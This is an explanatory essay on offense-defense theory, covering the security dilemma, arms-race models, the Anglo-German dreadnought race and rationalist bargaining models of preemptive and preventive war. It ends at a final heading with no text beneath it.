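# The Offense-Defense Balance, Hard-to-Limit Weapons, and the Incentives to Arm or Strike First

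## Why can one state's defense threaten another?

Offense-defense theory is an international relations theory about how weapons, geography and ways of fighting make conquest easy or hard, and how this affects the behavior of governments that fear one another. Its central claim is that heavy arms spending and war become more likely when attacking is easier than defending, even among states that don't want to conquer anyone. Political scientists built the theory mainly on the two world wars and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory also applies to arms control. A treaty that removes the weapons best suited to attack should make everyone safer, provided that governments can agree on which weapons those are and can check that nobody keeps them. These conditions are hard to meet for some technologies, and military artificial intelligence may be one of them.

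### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The theory starts from anarchy, which in this field means the lack of any authority above states to enforce the promises they make to one another, rather than disorder. A government whose neighbor breaks a treaty cannot turn to a court with police to enforce its rulings, so it has to rely on its own forces and any allies that help.

Suppose the governments of two neighboring states, North and South, want only to keep what they have. North has a flat, open border, so it buys tank divisions to repel an invasion. South's generals see that those tanks could also reach their capital in a week. They may well believe that North's present leaders are peaceful, but those leaders cannot bind their successors, so South buys tanks too. North knows its own purchase was defensive, so it takes South's response as a sign of hostile plans and orders more. Both have now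 spent heavily without becoming safer, and each has new evidence that the other is dangerous.

John Herz named this trap the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described a vicious circle in which groups gather power to escape the power of others, which pushes those others to prepare for the worst. Most later writers use the version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. His central point is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is mostly not true in private life, where a household can put bars on its windows without threatening its neighbors.

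Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the British fleet also put German trade and colonies at risk in every quarrel, whether or not anyone in London intended that.

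Leaders who overlook how their defenses can threaten others make the security dilemma worse. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation claiming to be its target should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection could only be evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis gives equal weight to the opposite mistake. British governments of the 1930s, anxious not to provoke a Germany they saw as merely insecure, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. The security dilemma describes trouble between states that want safety, but it does not show that any particular rival is one of them.

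A shared wish for peace does not solve the problem either. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau in which hunters can all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will still go for the rabbit, and voicing the doubt makes the others more likely to desert as well. Doubt has a stronger effect when misplaced trust would do more harm. A hunter who will starve without food today cannot risk waiting, and a state that a surprise attack could destroy is in much the same position. A state that could survive an attack has time to find out what its neighbor is really doing. Whether it could survive depends largely on how hard it is to conquer.

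### The price of conquest

Jervis says the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Which side has the advantage depends mainly on geography and technology. Oceans, mountains and rivers slow an attacker, as does anything that forces troops to cross open ground under fire. In the late nineteenth century, British officials valued Afghanistan as a buffer because it had few roads and no railways along which Russia could move its larger army toward India.

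"Easier" is a loose word, and Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replaced it with a ratio in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). Suppose the defender invests X in its forces, and the attacker must invest Y to build forces able to take the defender's territory. Then

offense-defense balance = Y / X

and a higher number favors the defense. If a country spends $10 billion on fortifications, missiles and troops along its border, and the cheapest force that could break through costs $30 billion, the balance is 3. If a new way of clearing minefields then cuts the attacker's bill to $15 billion, the balance falls to 1.5. Defense still has the edge, but conquest now costs half as much.

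The offense-defense balance matters most for whether two states can be safe at the same time. If each has $10 billion of forces, equally good for attacking and defending, then at a balance of 3 conquest would take $30 billion of forces. Neither state has nearly that much, so both are safe. At a balance of 0.5, a rival with $5 billion of forces could conquer a state with $10 billion. Each state would need more than twice the other's forces to feel secure, which is impossible for both at once.

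The balance measures how much an attacker must spend to conquer a country relative to what the defender spends, while power determines whether a particular attacker can spend that much. An attacker with $40 billion can conquer the country in the first example even though the balance of 3 favors the defense, but one with $20 billion cannot until the new mine-clearing method arrives. Because geography affects the cost of conquest, Glaser and Kaufmann assess the balance for a particular pair of states, not for the world as a whole.

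They also keep military skill out of the ratio by assuming that both sides choose the best forces and strategies they can afford. Without this assumption, an analyst could mistake a blunder for a property of weapons. In 1940 German tanks broke through the Ardennes, and France fell within weeks. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, thought that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have cut off the breakthrough and turned it into a disaster for Germany. If Brodie was right, the campaign is evidence about French deployment at least as much as about whether tanks favored the attacker. A state's chance of winning then depends separately on its resources, its skill and the balance, and an analyst who confuses them will misjudge what a new weapon changes.

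Governments act on the offense-defense balance they believe exists, which may be far from the balance that would exist if states used the best available strategies. Even experts disagree about whether anyone can measure the true balance.

### Arming, preempting and preventing

Jervis splits the offense-defense balance into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense. The cost ratio measures this, and it matters mainly for arms races. An arms race is a series of peacetime build-ups in which each state adds forces largely because its rival has done so. A state that arms for domestic reasons, such as pleasing its weapons makers, is not racing, though it may start a race by alarming its neighbors.

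The other question is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. The answers to the two questions often agree, but they can differ. For example, bombers parked on an open airfield may be cheap to protect in the long run by building shelters, but until the shelters are built, both sides may be tempted to strike first.

A state that attacks out of fear may be acting preemptively or preventively. An attack is preemptive if the state believes that its enemy is about to attack and that striking first is better than being struck first. The standard case is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. An attack is preventive if the state expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, fits this description because Iraq was not about to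 attack but might one day have had a nuclear bomb. The RAND Corporation study *Striking First* (2006) describes preemption as fighting first rather than second, and prevention as fighting sooner rather than later.

The clock is what separates them in practice. Leaders facing an imminent attack have hours or days to decide. Leaders who fear a shift in strength years away could wait, try deterrence and still preempt later if things went badly, which weakens the case for striking now unless waiting would itself close off the chance. Bismarck felt both pulls. He called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", yet he also said that no government convinced that war was inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy pick the moment. (Why two such governments would not strike a bargain instead is a puzzle for theories that treat war as failed bargaining.)

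True preemption is rare. *Striking First* describes the 1967 war as arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war in a century, while preventive wars, though also infrequent, are far more common. The label is still popular, partly because international law accepts genuine preemption as self-defense and usually rejects prevention. The Bush administration's 2002 security strategy used "preemption" for attacks on threats that had not fully formed. Mekay (2025), in *Airstrikes on Iran*, reports that Israel justified its June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, military bases and officials as pre-emptive. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) disputes that they were lawful self-defense. The United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026. D’Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, lists political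 and military leaders among the targets, along with the missile and nuclear programs. Bombing a weapons program because of what it may produce is preventive in the sense used here, and would count as preemptive only if the attacker also believed that it was about to be attacked.

### Nuclear weapons without a shield

Most theorists class nuclear weapons as defensive if both sides have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. The weapons look offensive because no state can reliably stop a large missile attack. But the offense-defense balance measures the ease of conquest, and second-strike forces make conquest not worth attempting, since the invader's own cities would be destroyed. Jervis argues that a state can offset whatever a rival spends on trying to destroy such a force by spending much less on protecting it, for example with more hiding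 places or harder silos. In 1978 deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than one percent of national output. Both sides can have this security at once, and neither gains by shooting first in a crisis. The protection is strongest for the homeland. A threat to accept national destruction on behalf of a distant ally is harder to believe, so the two sides can still compete over who looks more resolute, and they can still fight below the nuclear level.

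### Telling a shield from a sword

The balance is one of Jervis's two variables. The other, offense-defense distinguishability, is how easily others can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defense. (Whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology is a separate question that also affects treaties.) If North had bought fixed guns and concrete bunkers instead of tanks, South would have had much less to fear. Jervis thinks distinguishability could matter more than the balance, because an advantage for the defense only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two kinds of force nearly eliminates it. Peaceful states can then recognize one another by the weapons they buy. They also get warning, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them, and a treaty banning those weapons becomes an obvious option.

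Diplomats spent much of the period between the world wars trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, without much success. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if there was no fine line between the two. Simon had a point. Jervis proposes mobility as a rough test, since a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts are defensive by this test, and so is the broad railway gauge that Russia adopted, which hampered any army crossing its border in either direction. Most nations at the interwar conferences could also agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

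The difficult cases lie between clearly offensive and clearly defensive weapons. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. Forts can also free an army for use elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid and would rethink their policies.

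Under nuclear deterrence, defenses can be more threatening than offensive weapons. If each side's safety depends on its ability to destroy the other's cities, a system that protects cities is a threat because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. This was one reason for the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles.

### Four worlds

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

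| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | First world: doubly dangerous | Second world: a security dilemma, but states' needs may be compatible |
| **Forces look different** | Third world: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Fourth world: doubly stable |

In the first world, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to use them early. Europe before 1914 came close to this. Its leaders believed that whoever mobilized first could invade the other's territory and disrupt its preparations, and they saw little difference between an army built to attack and one built to defend. Jervis concedes that no case fits perfectly and that the theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without war.

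Jervis thinks the second world matches most of history. Fortifications and obstacles usually made attacking harder than defending, but the armies that supported them could also attack. In a nuclear version, both sides would rely on single-warhead missiles in hardened silos. Such missiles can be used for a first strike or for retaliation, so neither side can infer much about the other's intentions from them. But destroying one takes more than one attacking missile, so the attacker uses up its own force faster than it destroys the enemy's. If each missile carries several independently aimed warheads, the attacker can gain the advantage, because one missile may now destroy several. That change alone could move the rivals from the second world back to the first.

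Jervis gives only a hypothetical example of the third world. Both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and both become very good at finding submarines. The missile submarines needed for retaliation are distinct from the ships, aircraft and sensors needed to hunt the other side's submarines in an attack, so a peaceful state could prove its good faith by not buying anti-submarine forces. It might still buy them, because a government that knows it would never strike first finds it hard to imagine that its efforts to protect itself frighten anyone.

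If the submarines stay hidden, the same two states are in the fourth world. Each can build as many submarines as it likes without endangering the other's, which removes the main military reason to match the rival's numbers.

Jervis also says that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have belonged to this fourth world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and armies that knew this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same article that, for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, nobody could have distinguished Europe's offensive forces from its defensive ones. That would put prewar Europe in the second world instead of the fourth, though its leaders in 1914 acted as if they were in the first.

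## How does an advantage for the attacker drive arms races?

An advantage for the attacker raises the price of answering a rival's build-up, so each answer is larger and the race goes on for longer. A simple illustration shows how. Suppose North and South each want enough forces to defeat an attack by the other, plus a safety margin m to cover hidden weapons and bad luck. If the offense-defense balance is r = Y/X, a defender can hold off a rival with 1/r as much force as the rival has. Each state therefore wants

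x = (rival's forces) / r + m

When the two states hold equal forces, the rival's forces are also x, so x = x/r + m. Solving for x gives the level at which both are content:

x = mr / (r − 1)

The table below uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars, with a margin of 10. Both states start with no forces, and every year each buys what it needs to match the forces the other held the year before.

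| Balance r | Cost of offsetting a rival's extra 1 | Each state's forces in years 1 to 4 | Level that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 10, 13.3, 14.4, 14.8 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 10, 16.7, 21.1, 24.1 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10, 19.1, 27.4, 34.9 | 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10, 30, 70, 150 | none |

After four years, the race is nearly over at a balance of 3 but has barely started at 1.1, where the defense still has a slight edge. Most of the increase in the arms each state needs comes as the balance approaches 1. The fall from 3 to 1.5 adds 15 to that need, while the much smaller fall from 1.5 to 1.1 adds 80. At 1 or below, no level of arms satisfies both states, and they keep building until one of them runs out of money, gives up or attacks.

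Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends, and the second column gives the amount. He argues, without formulas, that if the defense has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, the rival then responds with a still smaller addition, and the buildup levels off. By the same arithmetic, if a scare makes North alone want an extra $1 billion of margin, the two states together end up adding $1.5 billion at a balance of 3, but $11 billion at a balance of 1.1.

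Hoag (1961), in *On Stability in Deterrent Races*, worked through a small example with missiles and cities. An undefended city has a 20 percent chance of surviving one missile. A defense that stops 30 percent of arriving missiles raises that chance to 44 percent. But if the attacker responds with two more missiles, the chance falls to 8.5 percent, lower than the original 20 percent. Whether the defense is worth buying depends on whether it costs less than the two extra missiles. Hoag's first condition for a civil defense program was that this cost comparison favor the defense.

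A shift toward offense can also increase the margin. Jervis points out that when conquest is quick, even a rich state cannot count on its factories, because the war will be over before their products reach the army. It has to keep in peacetime the weapons it could otherwise have built after the fighting started, and react to ambiguous signs that a rival is arming. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that easy conquest also makes states more secretive about defense policy, and a state that knows less about its rival needs a larger margin. If the margin doubles to 20 while the balance falls from 3 to 1.5, each state needs 60 instead of 15.

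### Do states really react like this?

The illustration assumes that governments respond automatically to each other's arms, but a real government can decide that matching its rival isn't worth the money. Lewis Richardson began this family of models in 1919 with a pair of equations in which the rate at which each state builds arms depends on the other's arsenal. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, when defense budgets were high and highly sensitive to increases on the other side.

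Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, consider a case in which one side's new defenses make each of the other's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival might buy more weapons to make up the loss, or it might decide that its objective has become too expensive and buy fewer. Its choice depends on how strongly its demand for weapons responds to price. The reaction formula fits a state that believes its survival is at stake, since such a state will pay almost anything to keep up, but it fits an opportunist less well.

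An advantage for the attacker can still drive an arms race when states choose whether to arm. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two identical states that decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has a large enough multiple of the defender's forces. The states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still. They stop at one unit each if the attacker needs three times the defender's forces, at three if it needs 1.5 times, and at eleven if it needs 1.1 times. If equal forces are enough, they build forever.

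In Fearon's model, the level of arms at which both states feel safe also rises with how much a state can build before its rival notices and responds. In a version where the outcome of war is a matter of chance, the states sometimes fight at the very beginning because the build-up needed for a stable peace would cost more than it is worth. This becomes more likely as the balance moves toward offense, so a world that favors the attacker may see fewer long arms races than the table suggests, because some states would go to war at the start instead.

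### When a new weapon resets the race

If the balance shifts a little toward the attacker each year, both states need more forces, but old weapons keep their value and the side that was ahead stays ahead. A breakthrough, however, can make existing stocks nearly worthless. Suppose North has 60 ships and South has 20, and a new type appears that makes each old ship worth a tenth of a new one. North's lead of 40 old ships is now worth only 4 new ones, which South might build in a year or two. The two states then restart the race nearly level, even if attacking has become no easier relative to defending.

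HMS Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, made the world's existing battle fleets outdated. Earlier battleships usually carried four very heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship afloat. It cost about £1.8 million, only around a tenth more than the last British battleships of the old type. Britain had been far ahead of Germany in those older ships, and critics at home complained that the Admiralty had given up that lead. The Admiralty replied that the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships, so another country would build one if Britain did not.

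Germany joined the new race, but its first dreadnoughts cost about 37 million marks each, roughly 50 percent more than their predecessors, and it also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that they could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. In 1908 the German parliament raised the building rate to four large ships a year. The British government had planned to order four in 1909 but ordered eight after a public panic about German shipyards. British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907–08 to about £49 million in 1913–14. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had 17.

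The two navies' stated aims help explain why neither would stop building. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German program, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. The British Admiralty wanted 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany had. If Britain has 16 ships and Germany 10, Britain is satisfied, but Germany wants nearly 11. If Germany gets them, Britain wants 17 or 18. As in the bottom rows of the table, no pair of fleets satisfies both. But the gap between the two aims was small, and in early 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. By then the German army had priority for new funding.

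Attacking first did not become attractive during the dreadnought race between Britain and Germany. Jervis notes that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to destroy a fleet that stayed in harbor, and that everyone knew it. At the start of the war, each navy prepared to defend itself. The ships still fed an arms race because the main way to counter a battleship at sea was with another battleship, so Britain had to spend something like a pound to offset each pound Germany spent. Samuel Huntington's list of arms races that did not end in war, which Downs and colleagues reproduce, includes this one and dates it from 1898 to 1912. That description fits the naval competition, although the two countries were at war two years later and the race had done a good deal to make them enemies.

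### The cost of an armed peace

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) treats peacetime military spending as a cost of anarchy. In its model, this waste arises even without uncertainty about a rival's intentions, which is the cause given in standard accounts of the security dilemma. It arises because paying for arms to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to a state.

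Suppose two states, North and South, each have an income of 100 a year. If each must spend 5 on arms to deter the other, peace leaves 95 for everything else. If each must spend 30, peace leaves only 70, and a war that removed the rival for good would free the other 30 every year. A heavily armed South is therefore more tempted to gamble on war than a lightly armed one, so North needs still more arms to deter it, and the extra burden makes North more tempted in turn. The two can disarm only so far, because below a certain level of arms either one would do better to build up and attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

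Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give Germany in the 1930s as an example. Its military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and many cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's central administrative office, warned that finishing the arms program without going to war would seriously damage the economy, because a large part of industry would lose its orders. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so the case shows at most that the cost of arming added to the pressure for war.

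### Can a large advantage for the attacker make states better off?

Bressler and colleagues extend Fearon's model to cases where war happens. Two identical states choose how much of their income to spend on arms, and then whether to attack. If they fight, one of them wins everything and never has to arm again, and the other disappears. Surprisingly, as the balance shifts from a strong defensive advantage to a strong offensive one, the states' total welfare first falls and then rises.

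When defense is strong, both states can deter attack cheaply, which is the best outcome. As attacking gets easier, keeping the peace requires more arms and welfare falls, as the table shows. Eventually no affordable level of arms will deter an attack, and the states fight. These results agree with Jervis. But once the offense has the advantage, strengthening it further raises welfare, for two reasons.

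One is that extra forces matter less. In the model, an attacker with forces A facing a defender with forces D wins with probability

A / (A + rD)

where r is now the ratio of forces that gives the attacker an even chance. At r = 1, an attacker that adds 10 percent to an equal force raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. At r = 0.1, the same addition raises it only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent. Being the one who attacks now decides nearly everything, so a state gains little from devoting its whole economy to the war. Arms are worth most when neither side has an advantage, and that is where the biggest war efforts occur.

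The other reason is that wars get shorter when the offense has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate and leads to another. By their formula, a war takes an average of 11 operations when the defense has a tenfold advantage, two when neither side has an advantage, and 1.1 when the offense has a tenfold advantage. If each operation costs the same, a war is much less expensive to fight in the last case than in the other two.

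Napoleon's campaigns are the main illustration. In 1805 he marched on Austria with the 210,000 men he had at hand and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1806 he attacked Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, so his army could not feed itself from the countryside or quickly force a decisive battle. He spent the first half of 1812 preparing an army of 685,000, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. These campaigns fit the pattern, but Russia was harder to beat than Austria for several reasons, and three campaigns by one general can't establish a general law.

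The right-hand side of the U depends on strong assumptions. Victory must be worth having, which rules out war between states with second-strike forces. The loser must disappear permanently, with no occupation to pay for and no revolt. There must be only two states, so that the winner has no one left to arm against. When the offense has the advantage but war is still unattractive, the model allows both peace and a war in which both states attack out of fear, and the welfare results assume that the states choose peace.

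The two-state assumption matters because, when there are more than two states, defeating one rival can put another within reach, as one of the paper's own cases shows. Toyotomi Hideyoshi used new siege cannons and a large permanent army to help end more than a century of civil war in Japan. Unification eventually brought a long peace at home. But by 1590 he had an enormous army and nobody left to fight in Japan, and in 1592 he sent it to invade Korea, in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

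Leaders also have to judge the balance correctly, and they tend to overestimate the offense. Bressler and colleagues list Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union and Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran among the wars whose planners expected a swift victory and got years of attrition. A government that wrongly believes it is on the far side of the U will start the kind of war that is worst in the model. The researchers urge caution and would prefer that states unite by agreement. Their result is best taken as a correction to the idea that every step toward offense must do equal harm, but it gives no reason to welcome such a step when defense is strong.

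### When racing is a state's best choice

A state in an arms race has not necessarily made a mistake. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that the usual debate over whether arms races lead to war leaves out the state's alternatives. His test is whether a build-up is the best available way for the state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests, and a build-up is dangerous when the state had a better option. If the state's situation does require more arms, a war that follows doesn't show that arming was wrong, because restraint might have left the state worse off.

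In his theory, Glaser considers power and the offense-defense balance together, according to a summary in GW Research (2012), George Washington University's research magazine. A state that is easy to defend has little reason to match every arms purchase by a richer rival. The rival's motives also matter. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. If the rival is insecure, the state also has to weigh the security dilemma.

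By this standard Britain, which depended on imported food, had a strong case for building dreadnoughts. Germany's case was weak because its security rested mainly on its army, the fleet took money the army could have used, and the challenge at sea pushed Britain toward France and Russia. Germany ended the race with a fleet too small to beat the British one and a more dangerous set of enemies.

Governments can fail the test by leaving out an option. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia were competing. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum therefore favored building. As Jervis points out, it did not mention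 the possibility that neither side would build.

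## When does it pay a state to strike first?

An arms race wastes money, but a war wastes far more, and governments know this before they start one. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it without fighting. Fearon (1995) therefore argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any explanation of why sensible leaders fight must show what kept the two sides from a deal both would have preferred. Showing that a government expected to gain from war, or that it feared its neighbor, is not enough.

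### The bargain that should exist

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than a fight. This range is $40 wide because a fight would cost them $40 in total.

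The same reasoning applies to states. Let the prize, such as a disputed territory, be worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A division that gives A a share x is better than war for both of them if

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs anything. A change in the balance of power moves the range without shrinking it. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, A can demand more, but B would still rather concede it than fight. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that values the prize highly has a low c even if it expects heavy casualties.

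The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their state's survival and that they roughly agree on the odds of winning. If both people in the example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. Rational leaders could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and proving a state's strength can harm that state. For example, before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

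The argument also assumes that the states can divide the prize. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, might in principle explain a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, disagrees. Two states could hold a lottery for the throne with the same odds as a war, and both would prefer it because it avoids the destruction. The problem is that the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway.

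Under anarchy, states can face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it has grown stronger. This can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and aims perfectly.

### When the first shot is worth too much

Fearon compares preemption to the problem facing two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a fair gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of later retaliation, which sustains many other bargains, doesn't help here because a dead victim can't retaliate.

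To put this in the model, let A win with probability p_f if it strikes first and with the lower probability p_s if B does. A can always choose to strike first, so it needs a share of at least p_f − c_A to stay at peace. B can also choose to strike first, and it will tolerate A having at most p_s + c_B. Some share can satisfy both only if p_f − c_A is no larger than p_s + c_B, which means

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

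Two states can avoid war only if the advantage of striking first is no greater than the total cost of war. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If A wins 57.5 percent of the time when it strikes first and 42.5 percent when B does, the advantage is 0.15, which is less than the total cost of 0.2. Peace is then possible if A's share of the prize is between 0.475 and 0.525. With no first-strike advantage, any share from 0.4 to 0.6 would work. If the chances are instead 65 and 35 percent, the advantage rises to 0.30. Each state then needs at least 0.55 of the prize not to attack, and no division can give both that much.

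In this last case, there are still divisions that both states prefer to war, since they cannot both go first. But there is no division that both would keep to when they could strike first instead. Powell treats this as a very fast shift in power. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own odds of winning fall from p_f to p_s without either side having built anything.

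Fearon doubts that this extreme case has often caused a war on its own. The leaders of 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other problems worse. In a range as narrow as 0.475 to 0.525, a small misjudgment of the rival's resolve, or a prize that is hard to divide, can be enough to move the states outside it.

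### When the rival is growing stronger

For a preventive attack, suppose that A would win a war today with probability p1, but B is growing, and A's chance will soon fall to p2. The prize yields 1 today and δ in the future, where δ can be larger than 1 because the future is long. Whoever wins a war today keeps the prize in both stages. If A attacks now, it can expect

p1(1 + δ) − c_A

If A waits, B can try to buy it off. The most that B can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. B can also promise A a generous share of the future, but A has to ask what B will do when the time comes. Once B is strong, it will fight rather than let A have more than p2 + c_B, the upper end of the new bargaining range. The best that A can hope for by waiting is therefore

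1 + δ(p2 + c_B)

A attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, and rearranging gives

δ(p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c_A + δc_B

The left side is what A will lose in the future as its strength falls. The right side is what A gains by accepting that loss instead of fighting. By taking the whole of today's prize peacefully, A gains the 1 − p1 it could not have expected to win by fighting. It also avoids the cost of a war, and B will concede a little extra later to avoid one too.

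Suppose the future is worth five times the present (δ = 5). A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, war reduces A's payoff by 0.2, and a later war would reduce B's payoff by 0.05 of the future prize. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.2 = 4 to A.

| A's future chance of winning (p2) | Left side of the inequality | Right side | Best result from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.25 | Peace is possible |
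| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 | A is indifferent |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 | A attacks |

This two-stage model simplifies models by Fearon and Powell, in which the bargaining never ends and each period is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. A δ of 5 here corresponds to a value of five-sixths for that fraction.

If the inequality holds, no offer from B can prevent war. If it doesn't hold, a workable deal exists, but A may not get it. When p2 is 0.6, for example, A needs at least 0.6 of the future prize to make waiting worthwhile, and B would concede up to 0.65 rather than fight. But if B could dictate terms, it would offer only 0.4, because A could expect no more than that from a later war. Fearon's own version lets the rising state dictate terms in this way, so war occurs in more cases than in the table.

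A may strike first because it fears the peace it will have to accept when B is strong, even if it doesn't believe B will ever attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil. B does not have to be especially greedy either, since it will lose little by pressing its advantage against a weaker A.

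### Why speed matters

Powell's general result is that war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after setting aside what each side could secure by fighting. If the states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, a fall of Δ in one side's chance of winning leads to war when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a single drop of more than about 11 percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to cause war. A drop of 40 points in one step therefore leads to war. If the same drop takes ten steps of 4 points, peace can hold, because at each step A can wait and still attack at the next with almost the same odds. B then has to compensate A for only a small drop at a time.

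A concession can also cause the jump. If the disputed land contains the only mountain pass between two countries, giving it up may suddenly change each side's chances of winning the next war, while giving up an equal area of farmland would hardly affect them. A state might give up the pass for peace if it could be sure that no further demands would follow. It can't be sure, so it may fight instead.

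In these models, A knows what B wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead considers a declining state that is unsure whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. A hostile rising state has an incentive to act friendly until it is strong. Limited containment short of war reduces that incentive, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The two sides compete to some extent even when their aims are compatible, but even with a large shift in power, preventive war makes sense only when the declining state knows that their aims conflict.

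The two-stage model also treats war as more final than it usually is, since the winner keeps everything permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize commitment explanations for this reason. If A could not trust B's promises before the war, it is unclear why A could trust them afterwards, unless A has destroyed B. A raid that sets back a weapons program by a few years leaves A facing the same choice again when B rebuilds. A gains less from such a raid than from a lasting victory, so the calculation above overstates the case for attacks that only delay B.

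A state that can deter its rival might still prefer to fight once rather than keep paying for deterrence, as in Fearon's model of an armed peace. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes. Eisenhower expected American forces to deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for them indefinitely would lead either to war or to some kind of dictatorship at home. If so, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

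### Does easy conquest make these dangers worse?

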